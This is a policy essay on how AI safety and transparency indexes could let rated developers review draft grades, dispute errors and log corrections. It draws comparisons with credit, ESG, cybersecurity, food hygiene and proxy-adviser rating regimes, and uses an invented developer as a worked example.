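Suppose that Tarnwick paid the rater for a certificate to show to a dozen insurers, and that the rater knew who would rely on it and for what kind of decision. A court might find that the certificate was shown to too few people for the actual malice rule to apply, as Scheindlin did with the Cheyne ratings. "Independently tested for data leaks" is also a statement of present fact, whereas a B+ is mostly a judgement. Calder would have a much better case, though it would still have to prove that it relied on the certificate and that a careful rater would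 have asked for the test report.

| Type of rating | Suit by the developer over a bad grade | Suit by a user over a good grade |
|---|---|---|
| Free public index | The main risk, though large developers usually have to prove actual malice | Low, because anyone may read it for any purpose |
| Private report sold to insurers or customers | Possible, with less constitutional protection if few people receive it | Higher, because the rater knows its readers and what they will decide |
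| Certificate paid for by the developer | Low, if the developer can keep a bad result private | Highest, especially if the rater helped to design what it certifies |

The *AI Safety Index* and SaferAI's published scores belong in the first row, although SaferAI's help with G42's framework resembles the agencies' work on SIVs in one respect. A public rater can move towards the last row by letting a developer use its grade in contracts or sales documents, as S&P let ABN Amro do. A rater that does not want that responsibility should refuse permission and print beside the grade what it has not verified. A specific warning, such as "we did not see the test report", is likely to protect the rater better than a general statement that grades are opinions, because it changes what a reader can reasonably believe.

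A rater that fears suits by developers will drop adverse findings, while one that fears suits by users will mark companies down when in doubt. In the earlier numerical example, a rater caught 80% of broken promises and wrongly flagged 30% of the companies that kept theirs, so keeping a promise was worthwhile for a company only if it cost less than 50. Suppose fear of users led the rater to catch 85% but wrongly flag 45%. Keeping a promise would then be worthwhile only if it cost less than 40, even though the rater was catching more breaches.

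Liability is less likely to have this effect if it depends on how the rater worked rather than on whether the model later caused harm. A rater that sells certificates could promise by contract to take reasonable care in carrying out named checks, such as reading the test report and contacting the firm that ran the test, without guaranteeing how the model will behave. It could then protect itself by doing the checks with care, but not by lowering the grade.

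## 2004 to 2026: advance notice, appeals and replies for rated companies

Moody's showed Compuware a draft report before publishing its downgrade of the company in 2002. Since then, regulators, business groups and food inspectors have written rules for such reviews. The rules differ on how much time the rated party gets, what it can dispute and who decides disputes. Depending on those details, a review can correct false alarms or let a company bargain over a grade it deserved.

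### A day's notice of a credit rating

IOSCO, the organisation of the world's securities regulators, issued its *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* in December 2004. The code asks an agency to tell the issuer the main information and considerations behind a rating before publishing the rating. The issuer can then correct "likely factual misperceptions" or raise other matters that the agency would need to know about to be accurate. The agency must consider the issuer's response but makes the decision itself.

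The code requires notice only "where feasible and appropriate". An agency that gives no advance notice should inform the issuer as soon as it can and generally explain the delay. Agencies could also depart from the code if they explained why.

IOSCO was wary of pressure from issuers and said that an agency's duties to them must not undermine its independence or its ability to publish on time. It also told agencies not to hold back a rating because of its possible effect on the issuer, investors or the agency. An issuer can therefore object that an agency has misstated the issuer's debts, but not that a downgrade would be expensive.

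The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) made at least 12 hours' notice compulsory. An agency could still notify a company at 8 p.m. on a Friday and publish at 8 a.m. on Saturday. In 2013 the European Union extended the minimum to a full working day and required agencies to give notice during the company's working hours.

*Disclosure and Presentation of Credit Ratings* (2023), by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains the timing. Notice sent out of hours counts only from when the company next opens, so a company that received the Friday email and opened at nine on Monday would have until nine on Tuesday. If it replies sooner that it has found no factual errors, the agency can publish immediately.

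EU law describes the purpose of this notice more narrowly than IOSCO did, mentioning only factual errors. It also requires the published rating to state whether the company saw it beforehand and whether the agency then amended it. Readers learn that the rating was amended but not how, so they can't tell a corrected debt figure from a concession to pressure from the company. A rater that wants readers to trust its changes should also give the reason for each one.

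The 2013 amendment also made it an infringement to leave a rating in place when an error in the method, or in how the agency applied it, affects that rating. This rule forbids what S&P did in 2006, when it decided to correct its volatility figure only for future products.

### Two days for sustainability ratings

ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Under a 2024 regulation, the European Union requires commercial providers to notify a company at least two full working days before they first issue a rating of it, so that it can point out factual errors. The company can ask to see, free of charge, the data that the provider collected, estimated or calculated about it. According to ESMA's *Application of two working day notification period* (2025), the two-day rule covers ratings issued from 2 July 2026. A provider that updates an older rating after that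 date must send the rating to the company for a fact-check at least once.

After publication, the company can complain about factual errors, but also that the provider applied its method wrongly or that the rating does not represent the company fairly. Nobody who helped to determine the rating can investigate the complaint. The regulation requires an outcome within a "reasonable period of time" but sets no fixed deadline.

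A complaint about weights will rarely succeed, because providers can change a rating only under their published methods, and the regulation leaves the choice of method to them. They must also keep records for five years that are detailed enough for somebody to reproduce the rating. An investigator can therefore check whether the original staff followed the method without deciding whether it was a good one.

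Outsiders with a stake in the matter can also submit "reasoned concerns" if they give their name and position. All but small providers should try to answer these within 30 working days. A campaign group could use this procedure to argue that a rating is too generous, which the rated company itself would seldom do.

The regulation exempts ratings that nonprofits publish for non-commercial purposes, unless the nonprofits charge companies to take part or charge readers for access. Small commercial providers can register for a lighter regime that exempts them from the notice and complaints rules for up to three years. Even if a free AI safety index counted as an ESG rating because it grades governance, its nonprofit publisher would probably be exempt. The publisher could still adopt the two most useful rules, free access to the data and a second investigator, at little cost.

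### Security ratings and the "disputed" label

Firms such as BitSight score how well other companies protect themselves against hackers, and insurers and business partners use the scores. Many of the rated companies never asked to be scored. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Firms Issue Principles for Cyber Risk Ratings Used by Insurers* (2017), JPMorgan's head of information security, Rohan Amin, complained that the rating firms kept their methods secret.

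That June, the two sides agreed on a set of principles, which the US Chamber of Commerce published. *Principles for fair and accurate security ratings* (Voci, 2022) lists JPMorgan, Microsoft, BitSight and BitSight's competitor SecurityScorecard among the supporters. Under the principles, a rated company can see its score and the data that changes it, challenge the score and send corrections. The rating firm should mark a challenged score as disputed until it resolves the challenge, and should update the score promptly after validating a correction.

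Companies have these rights whether or not they are customers, and SecurityScorecard promises both groups equal access to its *fast easy collaborative refute process*. Dun & Bradstreet, by contrast, steered dissatisfied businesses towards a paid service before the government's 2022 order.

The principles set no deadlines, do not say who should hear an appeal, and do not require evidence before a score is marked as disputed. A company could therefore object to a true finding and keep the "disputed" label beside it for months. If half of all bad scores carried the label, readers would soon ignore it. A rater can prevent this by adding the label only when a company sends evidence and removing it on the day it decides the appeal.

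### Restaurants can appeal, reply or ask for a new inspection

Council inspectors in England, Wales and Northern Ireland rate the hygiene of food businesses from 0 to 5. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme safeguards for businesses* describes three ways a business can respond to a disappointing rating.

A business that thinks its rating is wrong has 21 days to appeal, and the public website shows the rating as "awaiting publication" until the appeal ends. The council's lead food officer, a deputy or an officer from another council decides the appeal within 21 days. The officer who gave the rating cannot decide it. A business that still disagrees can go to court, but the rating is published in the meantime.

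A business that accepts the rating and has fixed the problems can ask for a new inspection. It must explain what it has done and should include evidence, such as receipts or photographs. The inspector arrives unannounced and checks overall hygiene, so the rating can fall as well as rise.

The business can also publish a reply beside its rating. Pembrokeshire County Council's *Food Hygiene Ratings* tells owners to describe improvements or unusual circumstances in the reply, not to criticise the inspector or the scheme. Councils can remove remarks that are offensive, defamatory, clearly inaccurate or irrelevant. In Northern Ireland, the agency has seven days to publish a reply, according to the notes to *Section 5* of the food hygiene law. The *Food Hygiene Rating (Wales) Act 2013* says only that the agency "may" publish one.

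Wales keeps the best figures on how businesses use these options. According to the Food Standards Agency's *The Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* (2024), businesses made 75 appeals in the year to November 2023. Councils raised 15 of the ratings, lowered one and left 59 unchanged. Earlier reports to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, give similar results. Ratings changed in 16 of 100 appeals in 2016–17 and in 19 of 98 in 2018–19.

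Appeals succeeded more often for businesses in the middle of the scale. In the latest year, councils raised 6 of the 38 appealed ratings of 0, 1 or 2, and 9 of the 37 higher ones. This may be because a small correction is more likely to change a borderline rating, but the numbers are too small to be sure. They also don't show whether councils were right not to raise the other ratings.

Businesses asked for a new inspection 611 times, about eight times as often as they appealed, although an inspection cost £180 and an appeal was free. About 94% got a better rating and 3% a worse one, which is unsurprising because they had to make the improvements first. A separate route for improvements lets a restaurant that has cleaned its kitchen seek a new rating without claiming that the inspector was wrong. It also keeps improvements out of the count of inspectors' mistakes.

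Hardly any businesses reply to their food hygiene ratings. *A review of policy and procedures for the Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*, by the food safety consultant John Barnes (2019), found 72 live replies on the scheme's website when about 132,000 businesses had a rating below 5, or roughly one reply for every 1,800 businesses. Most owners knew they could reply. Trade bodies told Barnes that their members would rather spend the time improving the rating, and that local newspapers sometimes treated a reply as an admission of guilt. Readers had to open a separate page to see a reply, and only about 15% did.

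A right of reply is a poor substitute for correcting mistakes when few people use it and even fewer read the replies. A large AI developer has a press office and more reason to reply, but its reply will also do little good if readers have to search for it.

Trade bodies also doubted that councils could fairly judge appeals against their own ratings. However, most of those Barnes interviewed thought an independent panel might add cost and delay, and preferred letting businesses ask for an officer from another council. AI raters could similarly review each other's disputed findings, provided the reviewer had not relied on the same evidence.

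Waiting for appeals delays warnings to customers. In Wales a rating of 5 goes online as soon as the council uploads it, but lower ratings, including those customers most need to see, appear three to five weeks after the inspection. An index that publishes nine companies' grades on one day would have a further problem if it held back one grade during an appeal, because a blank beside one company's name would suggest a bad grade. It makes more sense to hear from all nine companies before the common publication date.

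| | Notice before publication | What the rated party can contest | Who decides | What readers can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOSCO code, 2004 | Where feasible, with no set time | Factual misunderstandings and other matters that affect accuracy | The agency | Whether the issuer took part |
| EU credit ratings, since 2013 | One full working day | Factual errors | The agency | Whether the agency amended the rating after the company saw it |
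| EU ESG ratings, from July 2026 | Two full working days before the first rating | Factual errors beforehand, and also the use of the method in a later complaint | For complaints, staff who did not work on the rating | The method and the complaints policy |
| Security-ratings principles, 2017 | None required | The score and the data behind it | The rating firm | A "disputed" label until the firm decides |
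| UK food hygiene ratings | 21 days to appeal | Whether the rating was right at the inspection | Another officer or council | The final rating and any reply |

### The fight over proxy advisers

Proxy advisers tell shareholders how to vote at company meetings. The two largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, advise pension funds and fund managers on director elections, executive pay and mergers. A recommendation to vote against a pay plan is in effect a bad grade for the board. Investors pay for the advice, and for years American companies have sought a right to see and answer it.

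The companies base their case on the advisers' errors, complaining of wrong pay figures and comparisons with unsuitable competitors. The advisers cover thousands of meetings, many of them in a few months each spring. In *Are Proxy Advisors Really a Problem?* (2018), written for a business-backed group, Frank Placenti found 107 company filings from 2016 to 2018 that alleged 139 significant problems. Many of these allegations concerned analysis rather than facts. But a correction to proxy advice can come too late to undo the damage, because investors may vote soon after receiving the advice and the company cannot rerun the meeting.

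The advisers and many of their clients answered that most of these disputes were about judgement. They feared that a compulsory review would delay the advice and give managers a private chance to press for a better recommendation. Investors were paying for an independent view of the managers. An adviser that had to show managers every draft might also soften its criticism to avoid an argument or a lawsuit.

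In November 2019 the SEC proposed giving companies three or five business days to review proxy advisers' voting advice, depending on how early the companies filed their own documents, and two more business days to review the final version. Advisers often deliver their reports only two or three weeks before a meeting, so a review of up to seven business days could have used up much of the time investors had to read them.

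The SEC dropped the advance review from its final rule in July 2020. Advisers only had to make their advice available to the company by the time they sent it to clients, and give clients a way to learn of the company's written response before the vote. This removed most of the delay, but a company that sees a report at the same time as investors can only reply to an error, not prevent it from reaching them.

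Under new leadership, the SEC said in 2021 that it would not enforce these requirements, and in July 2022 it repealed them, saying they risked making the advice less timely and less independent. It kept the requirement to disclose conflicts of interest. Business groups sued, and two federal appeals courts disagreed about the repeal. In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the SEC had not properly explained why it now took seriously risks it had played down in 2020. In September the Sixth Circuit upheld the repeal, accepting that the agency could weigh the same considerations differently.

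A third case made their disagreement largely irrelevant. The SEC had based its rules on its power over people who "solicit" shareholders' votes. ISS argued that an adviser that answers a client's request for advice is not soliciting votes. A federal judge in Washington agreed in February 2024, and the appeals court there upheld the ruling in July 2025. The notice requirements were conditions for an exemption from the solicitation rules, so an adviser that is not soliciting does not have to meet them.

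Politicians then tried other methods. A 2025 Texas law required advisers to tell clients and the company concerned when their advice was not based solely on shareholders' financial interests. In August a federal judge blocked Texas from enforcing it against ISS and Glass Lewis while they challenged it under the First Amendment, which was also the basis for the Supreme Court's decision in *Tornillo*. In December President Trump ordered the SEC to reconsider its rules on proxy advisers and the Federal Trade Commission to look into whether the advisers were breaking competition law.

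Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop offering a single standard set of voting recommendations in 2027 and would instead help clients apply their own policies. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management business said it would stop using outside proxy advisers for U.S. shareholder votes and rely on an internal AI system.

Glass Lewis had meanwhile found a way to reduce factual errors that met much of the advisers' objection. It lets many companies check the main data it will use, free of charge, before it finishes its analysis. They can correct a wrong pay figure, for example, but they cannot dispute the recommendation because they do not see it at this stage. After the report is published, they can also pay Glass Lewis to send their response to its clients. This charge is harder to defend, since a company should not have to pay to answer a mistake.

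The companies' strongest argument has less force against an AI safety rating, because shareholders vote only once, whereas a rater can correct a grade the next day and most future readers will see the corrected grade. This assumes readers will stop relying on a grade once the rater withdraws it.

### A withdrawn test of infant car seats

In January 2007 *Consumer Reports* published crash tests of 12 infant car seats. Most did badly, and the magazine recommended only two. It said that its side-impact tests simulated a collision at 38 miles per hour. The US government's road-safety agency repeated the tests and found that the magazine's had simulated one at more than 70. *Consumer Reports* withdrew the article about two weeks after publishing it, and the withdrawal was national news.

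In *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports* (2011), Uri Simonsohn used this mistake to study how buyers react to bad information. He compared online auctions of infant car seats that ended before the article appeared, after it appeared but before the magazine withdrew it, and after the withdrawal. Bids should have moved in line with the new results if buyers believed the tests, and the effect should have outlasted the withdrawal if buyers could not disregard those results.

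Bids responded to the new results, and the effect disappeared promptly after the results were withdrawn. This is encouraging, because people in laboratory experiments are often still influenced by information after learning that it is false. The buyers had good reason to pay attention, since they were bidding their own money on something that would protect their child.

However, the circumstances were unusually favourable, because *Consumer Reports* withdrew the whole test quickly, publicly and without qualification. Simonsohn's result is weak evidence about what happens when a rater quietly edits one score on a web page six months later. The withdrawal also could not restore the sales that manufacturers had already lost.

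The magazine might have prevented the mistake by showing manufacturers the test settings in advance. Their engineers could have noticed the wrong speed without seeing the magazine's verdict on their seats.

### When sellers could retaliate

Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other after a sale as positive, neutral or negative. Each could see the other's rating, so a seller could wait for the buyer to go first and answer a negative rating with another. The two could also agree to withdraw their ratings. This gave sellers a further reason to retaliate, because they could then offer to withdraw their rating if the buyer did the same. Some buyers with a genuine complaint gave a positive rating or none at all. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings and ended mutual withdrawals.

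In *Engineering Trust* (2013), Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels studied the problem using trading data and a laboratory experiment. In about 700,000 completed eBay transactions, roughly 70% of traders left feedback. The timing and content of the ratings suggested that many were responses to the other side's rating, and that sellers retaliated against negative ones.

In the experiment, participants traded and sellers could cheat by delivering less than they had promised. Some groups used a system like eBay's old one. In others, neither side saw the other's rating until both had rated or time ran out. A third version added a rating that only buyers could give. Both new designs made the ratings a better guide to sellers' behaviour, and participants trusted each other more and traded more efficiently.

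In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (2016), Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl followed about 15,000 eBay sellers from July 2006 to July 2009. They could not use the ordinary ratings to compare sellers' behaviour before and after May 2008, because buyers were freer to complain after that date. They instead used detailed ratings that eBay had introduced a year earlier. Buyers gave these anonymously, so sellers had never been able to retaliate.

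The detailed ratings rose after the change, especially for sellers who had been poorly rated before it. Sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate, so the improvement came mainly from sellers treating their customers better. Protecting honest criticism had improved sellers' behaviour, as the deterrence model predicts when a rater detects more of the real breaches.

The study has no comparison group of sellers unaffected by the change, and eBay altered other rules in the same period. The laboratory experiment makes the explanation more convincing, because its groups differed only in the feedback system.

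AI developers can punish a harsh grader by refusing to answer the next survey or withdrawing a researcher's early access to their models, and they can reward a lenient one with a job offer. A rater can limit this pressure by keeping each person's grades private and having other staff deal with the companies, while still naming the panel so that readers can judge the graders' expertise.

### Keeping a review to the facts

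The clearest way to prevent bargaining is to let the company check the evidence before anyone awards a grade, as Glass Lewis does in its data check. But a company that sees only the raw data cannot find mistakes in how the rater later applies a criterion or adds up the scores. The EU's ESG rules handle such mistakes through complaints after publication. A rater of AI developers could also send the company its findings on individual criteria before publication but withhold the overall grade.

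Suppose that a rater sends Tarnwick AI, the invented developer, its draft findings and allows it ten working days to respond. Tarnwick makes four objections:

- The rater has missed a safety framework in an annex. Tarnwick sends the link, and a second researcher confirms the date and corrects the finding.
- The rater should accept an internal policy where the criterion asks for a published one. This is a dispute about the criterion, so the rater either changes it for all the companies or for none.
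- Tarnwick published its test results last week, after the cut-off date. The finding was right on that date, so the rater leaves it and adds a dated note. It can rescore the company in the next edition, as a restaurant gets a new rating after a new inspection.
- A low grade would hurt Tarnwick's fundraising, and the company may not take part next year. The rater makes no change, because neither point bears on whether the findings are true.

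Only the first objection should change Tarnwick's result and no other company's. Someone other than the original scorer should decide it, and that person should not depend on Tarnwick for access, money or future work. Every company, including those that ignored the rater's survey, should get the same material and deadline. Otherwise a company could earn extra chances to improve its grade by cooperating, and the rating would partly measure cooperation.

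Agencies publish credit and ESG ratings continually, so a week's delay can matter to investors. The publisher of an annual index can wait ten days, and companies may need that time to find documents and get permission to share them. A longer period would help with complicated evidence, but it would also give a company more time to lobby. The studies of car seats and eBay do not establish the best limit. A fixed deadline at least stops a company from postponing a bad grade by asking for another meeting.

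The rater should then publish what it changed between the draft and the final version, with the evidence that persuaded it. EU credit ratings show only that there was a change. If Tarnwick's score rises by six points and the note beside it links to the annex, readers can check whether the company earned them. If the rater's only reason for the change is that Tarnwick objected, it should restore the original score.

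## 2023 to 2026: how AI raters handle company objections

No regulator tells an AI rater when to show a company its draft grade, so raters have devised their own procedures. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics, has published detailed figures about its procedure, which changed in each of its three editions.

### 2023: two weeks and 70 disputed scores

In its first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) sent each of ten companies its 100 draft scores, with a source and written justification for each score. The companies had two working weeks to object. They could rely only on information already public on 15 September 2023, so they could not gain points by publishing something new.

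All ten companies replied. Eight of them contested specific scores, an average of 8.75 each, and their totals rose by an average of 1.25 points, a net gain of one point for every seven objections. Even an objection that fails can show a rater which criteria confuse people. The researchers found that many objections came from misunderstanding a definition or a justification, so they rewrote these more clearly.

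Bommasani and colleagues promised to keep the correspondence private and encouraged the companies to publish their own replies. Their account of the process gives averages but does not list the scores that changed. Such a list would have shown readers which documents persuaded the raters. Publishing it would not have broken the promise, because the companies could support their objections only with public evidence.

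### 2024: companies write the first draft

In the second edition, the raters stopped searching for the evidence themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and 14 agreed. The raters reasoned that a company knows its own documents best and would want to present every one that helped its score. The change also saved them a lot of work.

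The companies then contested their draft scores over several weeks of emails and video calls. This time they could gain points by disclosing new information. On average, each company did so on 16.6 indicators during the whole process. The average score was 58, compared with 37 in 2023, and 14.2 of the 58 points came from the new information.

Some of the remaining rise may have come from documents that the raters missed in 2023. The averages cannot show how much, because six of the 14 companies were new to the index, two from the first edition had left, and others had released new models.

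Each company also checked its final report and approved its release. This is reasonable when the company has written most of the report. A safety rater should not let companies decide whether its own findings are published, because a company could then block a true finding.

### 2025: one week to begin with

Only seven companies submitted reports for the third edition, so Wan and colleagues compiled reports on six others. They sent all 13 companies, including those that had not cooperated, their draft scores and justifications, and asked for a first response within a week. Many companies followed up with long email exchanges and meetings, and this stage lasted from August into September.

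| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who compiled the evidence | The raters | The companies | Seven companies, and the raters for the other six |
| Agreement between two scorers before discussion | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Time to respond to draft scores | Two weeks | Several weeks | One week, then further discussion |
| Could new disclosures earn points? | No | Yes | Yes |
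| Average rise after companies responded | 1.25 points, for the eight that contested scores | Not given separately | 9.71 points |

On average, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained the most points, 19. Nearly a quarter of the points in the published scores came from this stage.

The agreement rate shows that two trained scorers usually read the same evidence in the same way, but they can agree without having all the evidence. If a document is missing from the report, for example, both will give the company a zero.

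### Why the rise of 9.71 points is not an error rate

The rise in the 2025 figures reflects both the raters' mistakes and changes in what the companies had disclosed, so the figures don't mean that the raters had got about one score in ten wrong.

Suppose Tarnwick AI, the invented developer, starts with 30 points and ends with 40. It gains three points by pointing out documents that the raters overlooked, one because the raters change how they apply a criterion to every company, and six by publishing information during the review that it had previously kept to itself. The raters had made at most four mistakes against Tarnwick, because the other six zeros were correct when they gave them.

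The rise also leaves out any undeserved points, which Tarnwick had no reason to report, and any mistakes it overlooked or had no time to dispute.

The 2023 figure is closer to a count of errors, because it excludes new disclosures. The eight companies gained ten points across 800 scores, or 1.25%. This probably underestimates the error rate, since it includes only mistakes that the companies noticed and could prove to the raters.

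Wan and colleagues would have to record the reason for each change to produce a useful error rate. They report that companies' responses led to the vast majority of the changes and that a few came from applying criteria more consistently, but they do not separate changes due to overlooked documents from changes due to new disclosures. A rater could do so by asking on its review form whether the information was public on the day it finished collecting evidence.

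New disclosures made during a review do less harm to a transparency index than they would to a safety index. A company that publishes how much energy it used to train its model has become more transparent, even if it did so only to gain a point. But when a company writes during a review that it will test its next model for dangerous abilities, it has only made a promise. A safety rater that gave full marks for that promise would encourage companies to write reassuring policies in the week before publication.

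### Finding the evidence before a company objects

The AI agent that searched for information on the six companies without reports of their own had different strengths from the human researchers. Wan and colleagues divide their indicators into the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. On resources, the agent added information on at most one indicator per company and missed up to eight that the researchers had found. Finding this information usually requires close reading of a few technical documents. On use after release, where the information is scattered across many pages, the agent added something on 3 to 14 indicators per company.

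A rater can have people read the main technical documents and use an AI agent to search policies, help pages and regulatory filings. The company would then not have to point out a page that the rater could have found itself.

The researchers had built the agent on Claude 4, a model made by Anthropic, one of the six companies it was searching for information about. Nothing suggests that the agent favoured Anthropic, but checking its findings would not reveal whether it had searched less thoroughly for the other five companies. Repeating the search with another developer's model would be an easy way to test this.

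### The critics who had to correct their own corrections

The dispute over BLOOM-Z shows that an objection procedure can work as designed and still leave errors. Hugging Face, the company graded for the model, was one of eight companies that contested scores in 2023. The published index still contained an error about who owned the computers, which critics at EleutherAI later pointed out. Because the correspondence was private, outsiders cannot tell whether Hugging Face did not raise the error or the raters rejected its evidence.

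The raters may also have asked too few people. BLOOM-Z came from a collaboration, and by the critics' count only four of the paper's 19 authors worked at Hugging Face, while three were from EleutherAI. When several organisations build a model, a rater should send the draft to each of them.

The index's researchers answered some of the criticism privately, and the critics quoted parts of their replies. The critics had complained that the index undervalued the release of a model's weights, and the researchers replied that releasing them could help a developer score on six indicators. The critics checked the scores and found that GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI had not released, had earned five of those six points, so the reply, though accurate, did not answer the objection.

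The critics' own work also contained errors. In Lambert's first version of *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), they rescored BLOOM-Z at 87% and complained that it had lost points for not disclosing the wages and locations of the people who prepared its data, but the published index had given it both points. The revised critique on EleutherAI's site lowered the score to 85% and dropped that passage, but a later paragraph still refers to it. The critics did not mark these changes, although they had flagged their oversight about access to the model.

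They had asked the raters to publish every score change, along with the arguments behind it and the name of whoever approved it. This was good advice for both sides. Without a dated log, readers who had seen the 87% could not learn from the revised page why it had become 85%.

Later editions addressed some of the criticism. EleutherAI had objected that a developer renting computers from a cloud company might not know how much energy those computers used. In 2025 Wan and colleagues began awarding the point to a developer that says it lacks the figure and names the company that has it. They attributed the change partly to discussions with companies and did not mention EleutherAI's critique, so the critique may not have prompted the change.

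The critics' broader charge, that the index was biased against openly released models, is harder to support. The highest score in 2024, 85 out of 100, went to the developers of StarCoder, another open model from a collaboration involving Hugging Face. They had compiled their own report under the same 100 indicators, so the raters did not have to find the documents themselves. Critics can still dispute the weight the index gives to open release. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the first edition, eventually appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but peer review cannot prove that one set of weights is correct.

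### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute asks companies for information before it grades them. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it emailed its survey on 20 April and collected evidence until 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time since the first edition that xAI had not answered.

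The Future of Life Institute's survey of companies can prevent some errors. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, had not published whistleblowing policies, but the institute could consider details that the companies gave in the survey or had published in related policies. However, a company answering the survey does not know what the institute's staff have found or missed. The survey's four sections cover whistleblowing, outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. None is devoted to current harms, the domain that includes lawsuits and military use.

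The Institute sent its completed evidence sheets to the reviewers on 3 June, the same day it stopped collecting evidence. Its methodology describes no stage at which companies see these sheets or their draft grades. Informal checks may have taken place, but the published timetable left companies no time to review the final evidence before the reviewers received it. The Institute could easily have added a pause of ten working days, since it did not publish the report until July.

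Companies also have a reason to answer the survey that has little to do with accuracy, because taking part is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. This may increase the response rate, but it means the Institute grades companies partly on whether they cooperate with it. The Institute could instead publish which companies answered and let the missing evidence affect the relevant findings.

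After publication, the Institute invites suggestions at two email addresses. The methodology does not explain who will decide a company's objection, by when, or whether the reviewers will see new evidence.

### How one reviewer can change a grade

The Institute's reviewers grade whole domains and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The Institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

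This makes the Institute's grades awkward to correct. If the transparency index's raters find a missed document, they can change a zero to a one and add up the scores again. The Institute's staff cannot calculate how much a missed document would have mattered to a reviewer, so they would have to send the corrected evidence back to everyone who graded the domain.

Such a correction could change a company's overall grade. xAI failed with a score of 0.65, just below the 0.7 needed for a D−. If three reviewers graded one of its domains and one of them changed an F, worth 0, to a D, worth 1, the domain score would rise by a third of a point. The overall score would rise by a sixth of that, to about 0.71, which is enough for a D−.

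The reviewers also seem to have applied one criterion unevenly. In 2026 the Institute added an indicator for military use, and it describes several companies that seek defence work, including xAI and Mistral. But it reports that the reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic. Anthropic could reasonably object to this, even if every fact about its own work is right. The Institute could answer by asking the reviewers to comment on this indicator for all nine companies.

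Confidential grades protect reviewers from retaliation, but they also prevent a company from seeing whether one harsh reviewer pulled down its average. Publishing the range of grades in each domain, without names, would reveal large disagreements. Because each domain has only a few reviewers, the Institute would first have to make sure that nobody could identify them from the range.

### The graders' own interests

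The Future of Life Institute selected reviewers for their expertise and a lack of conflicts of interest, but its methodology does not define a conflict. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored California's SB 53. According to the index, OpenAI opposed that bill. Another reviewer, David Krueger, founded the campaigning organisation Evitable. These commitments do not make their grades wrong, and both reviewers' biographies name the organisations. But having no financial ties to a company would not make a reviewer neutral about it if the company opposed a bill that the reviewer's group co-sponsored.

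One of the Institute's indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that the Institute itself organised. The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be controlled. When the Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, announced the 2026 grades, he warned that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", Axios reported. A rater can campaign and still grade accurately, but scoring companies on support for its own campaign makes it easy to accuse the rater of bias. The Institute could publish which companies endorsed the statement without counting it towards their grades.

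The Institute's survey asks each company about its financial, governance and commercial ties to its outside testers. The Institute could ask its own reviewers the same questions and publish the answers.

Wan and colleagues disclosed that Kevin Klyman, a lead researcher on the transparency index, began a role at Google, one of the rated companies, in October 2025. They state that the team had settled all the scores before then, that he took no further part, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

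### Mistakes that a proofreader could have caught

The Summer 2026 safety index contains errors that readers can find without inside knowledge. The summary of its methodology refers to "eight companies" and then names nine. The results table gives OpenAI a C, while the text below the table gives it a C+, both with a score of 2.28.

The table is probably right to give OpenAI a C. Elsewhere in the table, the Institute awards a letter only when a score reaches that letter's value. Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+ because a B− requires 2.7. A C+ requires 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C. OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition, so the table correctly marks a fall.

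A third error matters more to the company concerned, Alibaba Cloud. The Institute's recommendations for the company imply that it has had no reported whistleblowing incidents, in a sentence that also appears under Z.ai and DeepSeek. But the governance chapter cites "retaliation against [a] sexual assault whistleblower" at Alibaba Cloud. One of these passages must be wrong, and Alibaba Cloud could have pointed this out if it had seen a draft.

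Wan and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that ten of the developers they had contacted did not take part, but listed only nine. Small errors like these do not discredit either index. Still, the Institute should log even the correction to OpenAI's letter grade, because a reader who quotes the text will report a better grade than one who quotes the table. The Institute could write that it mistakenly gave the grade as C+ in the text and has corrected it to C, and that the score of 2.28 has not changed.

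### Updates and corrections at the other raters

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) suggested that Anthropic publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. Anthropic had published one by the Summer 2026 edition. The earlier finding should stay in the record because it is evidence that the company changed its practice.

SaferAI also has to distinguish such updates from corrections when it grades safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, and that five companies had been publishing new or fuller frameworks. If a company's score has changed since 2025, readers need to know whether the company rewrote its framework or SaferAI reassessed the old one. SaferAI could make this clear by printing the framework's version and date beside each score.

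SaferAI's format makes individual objections easy to handle, because a company can dispute one of the 780 published scores and cite another passage from the same document. A single correction will rarely change the total score much. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one score by a step of 25 percentage points would add about 0.4 points to the total. Google DeepMind would then have needed three such corrections to overtake Meta, which was one point ahead in 2025. SaferAI weights the criteria unequally, so an error in a heavily weighted criterion could matter more.

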